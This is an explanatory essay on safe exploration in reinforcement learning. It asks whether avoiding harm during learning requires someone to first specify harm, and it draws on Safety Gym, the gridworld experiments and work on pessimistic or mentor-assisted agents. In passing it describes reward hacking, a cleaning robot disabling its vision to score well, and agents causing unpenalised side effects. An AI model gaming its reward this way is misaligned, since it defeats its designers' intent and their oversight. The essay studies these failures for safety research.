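# Whether Safe Exploration Presupposes a Specification of What Counts as Unsafe

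## Exploration, harm during learning, and incomplete objectives

Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent try unfamiliar actions as it learns, without causing serious harm. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, and it matters most when those results are physical. A robot that learns to walk by falling over, for example, can break itself or hurt a bystander. Researchers have proposed many methods for safe exploration, but a general objection is that each can avoid only the harms that somebody has defined for it beforehand. If the objection is right, safe exploration also faces an older problem, which is that designers seldom manage to write down everything they care about. AI safety researchers usually treat the two problems as separate, with different causes.

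### Learning by trial and error

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of how machine learning systems might cause accidents, illustrates most of its points with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. At any moment the robot is in some state, which includes where it stands, where the dirt is and whether the mop is wet. It chooses an action, such as rolling forward or lowering the mop. The state then changes, and the robot receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing at its task. The reward function produces this number. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes the policy as a function π from the agent's internal state to an action. Learning means adjusting π to increase the total reward over time.

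The usual mathematical form of this set-up is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward function, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The designer supplies the reward function. The robot normally starts without knowing the probabilities and has to learn from experience what its actions do.

Nobody tells the robot which action would have been best. If it mops in circles, it learns the reward for circles but not for straight strokes, and if it settles on circles it may never find out. So it must explore, which means sometimes taking an action that looks worse on present information in order to learn more. One common method, ε-greedy, has the agent choose at random with some small probability ε and otherwise take the best action it knows. Another, R-max, treats every untried action as promising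 until experience shows otherwise. Amodei and colleagues point out that neither method tries to avoid danger. They suspect that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because a bad plan followed consistently for many steps can do more damage than a random action.

A bad experiment in a video game loses the agent a few points, but in an office or factory it may cause harm that nobody can undo, and the learning signal arrives too late to prevent it. The textbook section *Social Impact* gives the example of a robot that delivers coffee. The best way to deliver coffee may be perfectly safe, but while looking for it the robot may throw the coffee or hit people. It receives a negative reward only afterward, which makes another collision less likely.

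Engineers who train robots outside simulation still face the problem of harm during learning. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a training method that reduces falls and therefore the risk of hardware damage. The method makes learning safer without changing what the finished policy can do, so it clearly separates harm during learning from harm afterwards. It depends on a safe region that an engineer defines by hand and on a recovery controller that can fail.

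### What a reward for clean floors leaves out

Suppose now that the cleaning robot has finished learning and knows the office perfectly. Its designer rewarded it only for clean floors. A vase stands on the quickest route between two dirty patches. Knocking it over does not reduce the robot's reward and saves a second or two, so the policy that earns the most reward knocks the vase over. More training will not help, because the robot is already doing as well as it can by the reward it was given.

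A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it. But an office contains many other things an agent could damage, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment assigns no value to the others, so an agent that optimises it may wreck them for even a tiny gain on the task.

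An incomplete objective is a stated goal that omits something its designers care about. Economists study a similar problem in contracts, which are routinely incomplete because the parties cannot foresee every contingency, or because doing so would cost more than it is worth. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) extends the comparison to reward functions and concludes that researchers should plan for a lasting gap between what people want and what they manage to specify.

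*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple model to show how much damage such a gap can do. People care about L attributes of the world and want more of each, but the agent's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so at the frontier of what is possible, more of one attribute means less of another. In the office, for example, any time the robot spends steering around vases is time it could have spent on floors. The paper's first theorem is that if the agent keeps improving the world by its own objective until it settles in a final state, every attribute the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, put the freed resources into an attribute the objective includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

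Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving the omitted attributes to their minimum may not leave people worse off, because gains in other attributes might outweigh the losses. A second theorem gives conditions under which they do not. If, for every level of human welfare, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a bounded set, then no gain in one attribute can make up for an unlimited loss in another. Optimising an incomplete objective then eventually pushes welfare below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

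The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities can sum to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, equally weighted, and the other two cannot fall below zero, the optimum gives about 7 each to revenue and engagement and nothing to the others, for a total of about 14. In the paper's simulation, overall value rises for a while before it drops, so the early results would have looked encouraging. The argument depends on the assumption that the attributes compete for the same resources. If the robot can go around the vase without taking longer or cleaning less, the theorem does not imply that it will break the vase.

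In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify. They prove that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and stay down, because doing more harm would take skill.

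An exploring agent has nearly the opposite problem, since it does harm because it does not yet know what its actions lead to. The harms also differ in scale. Marklund and colleagues count a fallen humanoid as harmless, but *SafeExplorer* sets out to prevent that accident. For them, a catastrophe is an outcome far worse than leaving the world as it was before anyone deployed the agent. A broken robot is not nearly that bad, though it may still be unacceptable to the laboratory that paid for it.

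### Where researchers draw the line

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. A useful way to apply their scheme is to ask whether the harm would still happen if the robot had learned everything there is to learn. If it would, the objective is wrong. The broken vase, which they call a negative side effect, is an accident of this kind. So is reward hacking, in which the agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess can disable its own vision.

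Sometimes the designer could judge the robot's conduct correctly, but doing so often enough is impractical. The robot should treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, but it cannot stop to ask about every object on the floor. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call scalable oversight.

Safe exploration is a problem when the formal objective is correct and the robot would behave well if its beliefs were accurate, but it acts on too little information. The cleaning robot should experiment with different ways of mopping, but while it is still learning, it might put the wet mop in an electrical outlet. It would never do this if it understood electricity and had the right objective. The survey describes the aim as keeping exploratory actions from having bad or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. This is looser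 than a ban on every accident, because it allows some harm if the value of what the robot learns is greater. Distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those of its training and makes confident mistakes, belongs to the same category.

Engineers already deal with dangerous exploration by hard-coding ways to avoid it. A helicopter that learns to fly by reinforcement learning can carry a fixed routine that takes over whenever it gets too close to the ground and spins the propellers to gain height. Amodei and colleagues grant that this is good enough when there are few possible failures and the designers can list them all before training starts. They do not expect it to work for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, where there are too many possible failures to list. They make much the same complaint about penalizing a robot for breaking vases,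 in their discussion of wrong objectives.

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) made a similar distinction measurable. It introduced a set of environments, each a grid of at most ten cells by ten, in which an agent typically earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point for every step. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and captures what the designers actually want. When the two functions differ, the paper calls this a specification problem, because the mismatch imitates an incomplete reward. When they are identical, it calls the problem one of robustness, because the agent has the right objective but something in its situation makes that objective hard to achieve.

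One of the specification environments is a version of the vase problem. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where the agent can't move it back out. The hidden performance function deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall, while the visible reward deducts nothing for either. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect high reward regardless of whether the box could be moved back.

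Safe exploration is one of the robustness problems, along with distributional shift, adversaries and agents that can modify themselves. In its environment, a robot that is not waterproof has to reach a goal on an island without touching the water. If it steps in, it breaks and the episode ends. At every step the robot also receives its distance from the nearest water, which has to stay above zero even while it is still learning. This number plays much the same part as the cost function in constrained reinforcement learning, which penalizes unsafe states separately from the reward. Both algorithms eventually solved the task, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

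That result is less damning than it sounds, because neither algorithm had any way to use the distance reading. Rainbow also begins training with entirely random moves and reduces their share to one in a hundred over the first 900,000 steps, so the robot could be expected to drown many times. The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning does not use a safety constraint just because one is available, but it did not test methods designed around such a constraint.

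Leike and colleagues suggest that specification problems deserve higher priority than robustness problems. An agent that becomes more robust will probably earn more reward, so training pushes it towards a solution, whereas a faulty reward function gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault. In the island environment, the agent does have an incentive to stay out of the water, but it learns to do so by entering the water about a hundred times.

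The division has since spread beyond technical papers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts AI safety into robustness, specification and assurance, the last of which concerns whether people can analyse and understand a system. Not everyone accepts that safe exploration belongs under robustness, and the 2016 survey suggests one possible reason. Amodei and colleagues use the wet mop in the outlet as their example of unsafe exploration, but a few pages later they list shorting out an electrical socket, physically the same accident, among the side effects a designer might forget to penalise. If the reward function already penalises ruined sockets, a robot would cause the accident only out of ignorance. Without that penalty, it could go on causing the accident even after it had learned everything about the office.

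On the island, likewise, the environment's designers decided that water was the danger, measured the distance to it and gave the agent that measurement. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), a theoretical paper on agents that may decline to act, says that perhaps the simplest of several assumptions in use is that the agent knows the precise safety constraint from the start. When researchers class safe exploration as a problem where the objective is already correct, are they assuming that someone has already specified what is unsafe?

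## Why avoiding unsafe exploration seems to require a definition of harm

The argument that safe exploration depends on a specification of harm has four premises:

1. To avoid unsafe outcomes, a method needs a criterion that separates them from safe ones.
2. The dynamics of the environment, meaning the way its states respond to actions, do not provide this criterion.
3. So people have to provide it.
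4. Whatever criterion people provide will be incomplete.

If all four are true, safe exploration also has the problem of incomplete objectives. While learning, the agent may avoid every harm its designers thought of and still cause one they missed.

Researchers who work on safe exploration have acknowledged parts of this argument. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, begin by granting the fourth premise. Like Amodei and colleagues, they do not expect designers to list every bad outcome in a complex environment. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the criticism that training an agent under explicit constraints only moves the problem from the reward to the constraints, since designers can get either wrong.

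The third premise follows from the second only if the information has no other source. Ray and colleagues mention a proposal to infer what people want from the state in which they have left the environment. Nobody writes a rule, but the information still comes from people. The third premise is therefore plausible if "provide" covers clues that people leave unintentionally, and false if it means that somebody has to write a definition. The same ambiguity affects the whole argument.

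### What "presupposes a specification" can mean

Judging whether a training run was safe requires a standard, such as the hidden performance function in Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. Every method for safe exploration presupposes a specification in this sense, but so does every claim that a bridge or a toy is safe. In this sense the thesis is trivial, because it implies nothing about what the agent or its training process has to contain. For example, a robot that stays in its dock all day meets most safety standards without having access to any of them.

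A much stronger version of the thesis is that somebody must write an explicit rule before training starts. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues use such a rule in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* for a simulated gas turbine, where burning too much fuel causes humming that can damage the machine. They call a transition between states fatal if its reward is below a threshold, which they set at −1. The threshold and the dynamics together determine which states are dangerous. For example, a state is "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow.

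Supercritical states can have high rewards. With fuel at 0.9 of its maximum and humming at 1, the simulation's equations give a reward of about 3.2. But even if the controller cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming climbs to about 8.9 and the reward drops below −1 on the sixth step. Hans and colleagues think that designers can hardly specify in advance how safe each action is in each state, so their agent estimates this from data. People still choose the threshold, and the agent needs a safe state to start from and a backup policy that leads it out of danger.

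A written rule for what counts as unsafe can easily leave something out, so it would matter a great deal if every safe exploration method needed one. But a single method that works without such a rule would show that not all of them do, and there are several candidates.

The training process can consult a source of judgments, usually a person, instead of following a rule. A person who could never list every harm may still recognise one, or know how to avoid it, in a particular case. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, argues that prior knowledge has to reach the algorithm through either a formal specification or a procedure that involves a human. Kosoy prefers the procedure because human knowledge is often complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise.

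Designers can also give the agent a safe seed, which is a set of states or a baseline policy that they take to be safe, along with assumptions about how safety varies from there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) does this for a rover on an unfamiliar map. The rover starts with some actions known to be safe in particular places and cautiously adds others.

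The version of the thesis worth testing is that every method for safe exploration gets information about harm from a written rule, a source of judgments, or a safe seed (an initial set of states or actions assumed to be safe) and the assumptions that come with it. A method that explored safely using only information about the environment's dynamics would refute this claim.

### Two worlds with the same dynamics

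Suppose an office robot that clears desks finds two stacks of paper on one of them. It can throw away the left stack, throw away the right stack, or leave both alone, which it knows to be harmless. It has never thrown away either stack before. The owner needs one stack and considers the other rubbish, and the two possible worlds differ only in which stack that is. The papers look the same in both worlds, each action has the same physical results, and the robot earns the same reward for clearing the desk. The two worlds therefore have identical dynamics, but throwing away a given stack is harmful in only one of them.

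Let q be the probability that the robot ever throws away a stack, and let p be the probability that it starts with the left one if it does. The robot can base its choices only on its observations, which are the same in both worlds, so q and p are the same too. The probability that its first throw destroys papers the owner needs is qp if the owner needs the left stack and q(1 − p) if the owner needs the right one. These add up to q, so at least one of them is q/2 or more. The robot can be certain of safety in both worlds only if q is zero, which means it never throws away either stack.

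A faster computer or a better model of physics would not help, because the proof holds even if the robot knows exactly what each action does. Experience would not help either, because once a stack is gone, the robot sees a clearer desk in both worlds and cannot tell whether it has done harm.

A person in the robot's place might do better by looking at the papers. If one stack had handwritten notes in the margins and the other was old menus, most people would guess correctly. But they would be relying on knowledge of people that they could not have learned from watching what happens to paper in a bin. The example therefore supports the second premise, though it does not show that somebody has to write the missing information down.

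Suppose that the owner complains as soon as the robot throws away the wrong papers. The robot then has a cost signal but, like the coffee robot's negative reward, it comes only after the harm. If exactly one of k untried actions is harmful and the robot has no information about which, trying m different actions causes the harm with probability m/k. With a hundred actions, a robot that may run a total risk of 1% can therefore try only one, and trying fifty gives an even chance of harm. If the harm is a catastrophe, which is unacceptable even once, the robot needs information about which action is harmful before it acts.

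Two published results resemble the example of the desk but concern a different kind of ignorance. In the first environment that Kosoy describes, an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a state, which Kosoy calls a trap, where it can never earn reward again. A second environment is the same but with a and b swapped. No algorithm can do well in both without knowing in advance which one it is in. The agent does not know where each action leads, but it knows which states are bad, because Kosoy's hypotheses all share one reward function.

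Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, study an agent that explores without any reward so that it can later plan for whatever reward it receives. They state that an agent with no initial information about the system cannot ensure zero violations with high probability. Their agent starts out knowing the safety cost of each action in each state, but not the system's dynamics. They also give it a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin. With this policy and some further assumptions, the agent can, with high probability, explore without ever exceeding the limit, using about as much data as methods with no safety constraint.

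Even an agent with a complete cost function therefore cannot guarantee safety if it does not know the dynamics. The desk example shows that knowing the dynamics perfectly is not enough either.

### Keeping a way back

The robot that leaves both stacks alone shows a gap in the first premise, because it avoids the harmful action without being able to tell it from the harmless one. So a method does not strictly need a criterion that separates unsafe outcomes from safe ones. It could use a broader rule that forbids everything unsafe and some safe things too, as long as the agent can still do enough to learn. Such a rule might not need to mention any particular harm.

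One obvious approach is to forbid whatever the agent cannot undo. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) make this idea precise. They start from ergodicity, the property that an agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. In an ergodic environment, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake, and most exploration algorithms with good theoretical guarantees assume ergodicity. But a crashed helicopter cannot take off again, and Moldovan and Abbeel point out that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored very much.

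Their criterion requires the agent to keep a way back to a home state, s₀. The agent's belief about the dynamics is a probability distribution over the ways its environment might work. The experiment may end at a random time T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would bring the agent from wherever it is at time T back to s₀ with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics. For a helicopter learning to fly, a δ of 0.98 would mean at least a 98% chance of landing safely whenever the experiment ends.

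Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety requires a single return policy that works well enough across the agent's whole belief. They give the example of an agent that can move to a state with two possible exits. It knows that one of them leads home but thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. A return policy exists in either case, but the agent does not know which policy it is, so they consider the move unsafe.

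Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Any policy that meets it is also δ-safe, but the agent may explore less than it safely could.

They tested the method on a simulated rover with a map of Mars that covered 2 km by 1 km. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater but not leave. An ordinary exploration method soon got stuck in one. Over 15,000 steps, it reduced the uncertainty of the rover's map, measured as entropy, by 3,214. With δ at 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and with δ at 0.70 it was 35,975. Some caution helped the rover explore, but too much slowed it down. This is good evidence for the criterion where the main danger is getting stuck, but the simulation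 included no other kind of harm.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the agent's belief about the dynamics is. People also have to choose the home state, the value of δ and how to describe the state. In the Mars experiment, the state was only the rover's position, so a rover that crushed a valuable instrument and drove home would have counted as fully recovered. A more detailed description would include the damage to the instrument, but the criterion would still permit temporary harms. For example, a robot could knock somebody over and still meet the criterion if the bruise heals and the robot returns to its dock.

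Ray and colleagues object that the criterion also rules out good irreversible actions. They accept it as a rule of thumb for some robotics problems but consider it irrelevant to many others. An office robot that could never do anything irreversible could not take out the rubbish. In the desk example, the criterion forbids the robot from throwing away either stack if somebody is about to empty the bin, and allows it to throw away both if it can retrieve them later. The criterion makes any mistake easier to correct, but it does not help the robot choose the right stack.

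Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their framework can also limit the probability that the agent leaves a predefined set of safe states and actions. This could prevent some of the harms that can occur even when the agent has a way back, but only if somebody has defined the set.

### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter propose making the agent pessimistic about anything new. Their agent considers a countable set of world-models, each a hypothesis about how observations and rewards depend on its actions. It assigns a probability to each model and updates these probabilities as it learns. At every step, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β between 0 and 1, such as 0.95. It then scores each policy by its expected reward under whichever of those models is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest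 score.

An agent like this would seldom try anything unfamiliar, so it also has a mentor, which may be a person or an existing policy that people trust. Before it acts, it samples one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor's behaviour, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were true. It lets the mentor choose the action if that reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case estimate is zero.

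The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The number c comes from an imaginary model that matches the true world exactly until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. It is the prior probability of that pessimistic model divided by w.

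The proof works because nothing the agent observes before E can distinguish the pessimistic model from the true one. The agent therefore cannot dismiss the pessimistic model, and if β is high enough, it continues to take that model into account. Any plan that causes E at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose a different plan or, if every plan looks equally bad, ask the mentor.

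The agent does not need to be told what E is. Cohen and Hutter emphasise that the theorem covers unprecedented bad events even though the agent never receives a definition of "bad". They also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can even outperform its mentor. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

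This is a more serious challenge to the first premise than reversibility is, but the theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent's hypotheses have to include the true world, and a computer has to be able to check, within certain limits of time and memory, whether E has happened. Nobody can run the agent in practice except with very simple sets of models.

Choosing β is a less obvious difficulty. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 0.01 and c is 0.1. To keep the chance of failure at 1% or less, β has to be at least 0.99999. If the agent's prior favours simple models, an event that takes longer to describe will usually have a smaller c and need a β even closer to 1. Designers who do not know which event to worry about therefore cannot calculate whether they have made the agent pessimistic enough.

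The theorem also does not stop the mentor from causing E. It protects against a catastrophe only if people can trust the mentor not to cause one, so the information about harm comes in through the mentor. In the desk example, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably not throw away either stack on its own. If it asks for help, a mentor familiar with the owner throws away the rubbish without ever having to define harm. Cohen and Hutter note that people might trust a mentor never to carry out a certain sequence of actions, even though the mentor may not recognise that it leads to disaster.

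The theorem does not rule out harms that have a precedent. If the mentor has always cleaned the floor with a solvent that slowly poisons the staff, the agent may continue to use it, because doing so is not unprecedented. A designer could try to count each further use as a new event, but at that level of detail almost everything the agent does is new. The theorem also does not distinguish good events from bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented disaster in an office would probably also refuse to carry somebody out of a fire, unless it had seen the mentor do so or the mentor took over.

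### Treating catastrophes as very large losses

Safe exploration may not need its own criterion. The regret of a learning agent is the total reward the best policy would have earned minus the agent's actual total. If a catastrophe is just a very large loss of reward, an agent that keeps its regret low enough has to avoid catastrophes, so safe exploration would be the same as efficient learning.

This makes safety depend entirely on the reward function. The cleaning robot that breaks the vase, for example, has zero regret under the reward it was given. The criterion also counts against some good behaviour. If the robot regularly stops to help people who have fallen, it loses a little reward each time, and its regret keeps growing.

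Even a reward function that includes every harm may not be enough, because learning theorists usually consider regret low if it is sublinear, meaning that the total over T steps grows more slowly than T, so the average per step approaches zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that using this standard implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible, since an agent can make any number of serious mistakes as long as the average falls.

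If regret grows as the square root of the number of steps T, then after a million steps the total is 1,000 and the average is only 0.001. If the designers count a death as a loss of 100, that total could include ten deaths. The robot that throws away the wrong stack, hears the complaint and never does it again counts as a successful learner, because a single loss has a negligible effect on the average over a long enough time.

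A trap, by contrast, reduces reward at every later step, so the average loss never disappears. Sublinear regret therefore requires avoiding traps, but Kosoy's pair of environments shows that no algorithm can guarantee this without prior knowledge. Theorists usually assume that there are no traps, or divide time into episodes so that a trap in one does not count against the agent in the next. Kosoy points out that algorithms with sublinear episodic regret for a general enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

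*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a similar result for agents guaranteed to eventually perform optimally in any environment. Unless such an agent can expect near-maximal reward forever, it has to keep trying everything. Eventually it either causes each conceivable event or loses the ability to cause it. Its own destruction is one such event, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, and the paper counts the latter as incapacitation.

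Plaut and colleagues replace sublinear regret with a much stricter goal. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Small risks compound, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. This total has to approach zero, whereas sublinear regret only requires the average per step to do so.

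In the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help at a vanishing fraction of steps is provably almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The worst case is an environment with so many unrelated situations that the agent can ask about only a few of them. It has to guess in the rest, and the small risks of guessing wrong accumulate.

The agent can succeed if two further assumptions hold. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a standard algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The other, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is that the mentor's action in one situation is also fairly safe in similar ones. Copying that action in another situation reduces safety by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The agent then mostly acts for itself in familiar situations and asks the mentor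 about unfamiliar ones. Over time, its regret and its rate of asking both approach zero.

The rate of asking can fall very slowly, though. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the upper bound on the number of questions over a million steps is about 100,000 if a single number describes each situation, and about 720,000 if ten numbers do. An agent might need less help in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

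Kosoy had already obtained a similar guarantee for environments with a finite number of states, by assuming an advisor who never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action. The algorithm counts an action as safe only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis the agent has not yet discarded. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) later extended the approach to infinitely many states. In that setting, some errors are irreversible and the agent also has to earn reward, but its regret and the number of questions it asks a mentor both grow more slowly than time.

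In the 2024 model, the agent never observes the payoffs, and the same algorithm works for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The designers do not have to define catastrophe, so these results refute the claim that safe exploration always needs an explicit rule. They do not refute the broader thesis, because the agent still learns what is safe from the mentor's choices and from the assumption that similar situations call for similar actions. That assumption fails if two stacks of paper look almost identical and only one is rubbish. The guarantee also compares the agent with its mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

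## Constrained reinforcement learning and Safety Gym

In most experiments on safe exploration, the designers write a cost function before training instead of relying on a mentor, and the algorithm tries to keep the agent's costs within a limit while it learns. This approach, called constrained reinforcement learning, usually relies on an explicit definition of harm, so the problem of incomplete objectives affects it directly. In 2019, Ray and colleagues at OpenAI proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They also built Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing algorithms, and replied to the objection that constraints only move the specification problem elsewhere.

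### Maximising reward under a limit

The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds one or more cost functions, c₁ to cₖ, to an ordinary Markov decision process, along with a limit dᵢ for each of them. Let J_r(π) be the total reward that policy π earns in an average episode, and let J_cᵢ(π) be its average total of cost i. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π for which J_cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i.

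Suppose each bump into furniture adds 1 to the cleaning robot's cost, which is limited to 2 per shift. The limit permits a policy that cleans 80 tiles with one bump but rules out one that cleans 100 tiles with five bumps, no matter how much reward the second policy earns.

The limit applies to an average, though. A robot that bumps into furniture 20 times in one shift out of ten, and never in the other nine, also averages 2 per shift. Researchers can instead limit the probability of a high total cost, the average cost of the worst episodes, or the cost in each state separately. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for constrained algorithms, uses the ordinary average because it is the most widely used.

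If a single bump would be a catastrophe, the designers can set the limit to zero. If costs are never negative, an average cost of zero means the policy has no chance of incurring any. But the limit applies to the policy the algorithm is meant to find, and the policy it starts with will often exceed it.

### How the penalty rises

OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) explains constrained reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers fix the fine before training. If trips pay well enough, the car may learn to drive recklessly because its earnings outweigh the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designers choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car's collisions fall to that rate.

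The Lagrangian method does this with a penalty weight λ, which can never be negative. With a single cost, the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

and regularly updates the weight. In the simplest version, the new weight is

max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a learning rate. The weight therefore rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below.

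*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, starts λ at 0.001 and uses a learning rate of 0.035 and a limit of 25. If a robot averages 60 unsafe steps per episode, it exceeds the limit by 35, and the simple rule gives a new λ of 0.001 + 0.035 × 35 = 1.226.

Suppose that all 60 unsafe steps come from a shortcut that the robot takes six times per episode. Each time, the shortcut earns 2 extra points of reward and involves 10 unsafe steps, so its net value is 2 − 10λ. At the starting weight this is 1.99, so the shortcut is worth taking. After the update it is about −10.3, and the robot should stop.

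If it does stop taking the shortcut, its cost falls to zero, which is 25 below the limit. The next two updates reduce the weight to 0.351 and then to zero, and the shortcut becomes worthwhile again. Real policies change more gradually, but Ji and colleagues also report that a high learning rate makes the weight swing excessively, while a low one slows learning.

Ji and colleagues actually update λ with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each step. Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate, however far the cost is over the limit, so the weight rises only to 0.036. If the excess stays at 35, the sixth update takes the weight past 0.2, the point at which the shortcut no longer benefits the robot. Their batches contain 20,000 steps each. With one update per batch and episodes of 1,000 steps, the robot would take 7,200 unsafe steps before training began to discourage the shortcut.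 A higher starting weight would make early exploration safer but, as Ji and colleagues note, could also keep the agent from learning the task.

If breaking a vase has a cost of zero, the penalty for breaking it is λ × 0, which is zero however high λ rises. A high λ can even make harms with no assigned cost more likely. If a robot has to either cross an area with a positive cost or drive through a vase with none, raising λ gives it more reason to hit the vase.

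### What people still have to decide

According to OpenAI, an advantage of constrained reinforcement learning is that designers choose outcomes and the algorithm works out the trade-offs. The algorithm finds the penalty weight λ itself, but people have to give it a cost function, a limit on the cost and, if there are several kinds of harm, a way to combine them.

The cost function determines which events count as harm and how much each one counts. In Safety Gym, the default cost is 1 for each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so a hard collision receives the same cost as a light touch of the same duration.

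The limit determines how much of this harm is acceptable. Ray and colleagues defend limits by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for the temperature of a motor but less so for collisions with people, where fewer is always better. Their experiments allow an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode in every environment. A limit is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but choosing one still means trading safety against performance. Tomilin and colleagues found that tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by much more than loosening it to 35 increased it.

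A CMDP can have a separate limit for each kind of harm, and Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each, but Ray and colleagues combine these costs into one number in their experiments. A step has a cost of 1 whether the robot touches a fragile object, collides with a moving one, or does both. An agent can therefore stay within its limit by reducing one kind of accident while causing more of another. The designers have implicitly decided that a step with one kind of harm is exactly as bad as a step with any other.

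### The vase that costs nothing

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat surface and has one control for turning and another for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot can be given one of three tasks. In Goal it has to reach a series of places, in Button it has to press whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it has to move a box to a series of places. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

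The arenas contain several kinds of things to avoid. Vases are small blocks that represent fragile objects, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects. Pressing the wrong button can also count as unsafe. Hazards are circles on the ground that have no physical effect on a robot driving across them, and they are unsafe only because the cost function penalizes entering them.

Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has nothing to avoid, level 1 has some unsafe elements and level 2 has many more. In Goal1, the level 1 version of the Goal task, the robot has to avoid hazards. The arena also contains a vase, but hitting it adds no cost. In Goal2, hitting a vase adds a cost of 1 per step. Push1 likewise contains a pillar that the robot can hit without adding to the cost, while hitting a pillar in Push2 does add to it.

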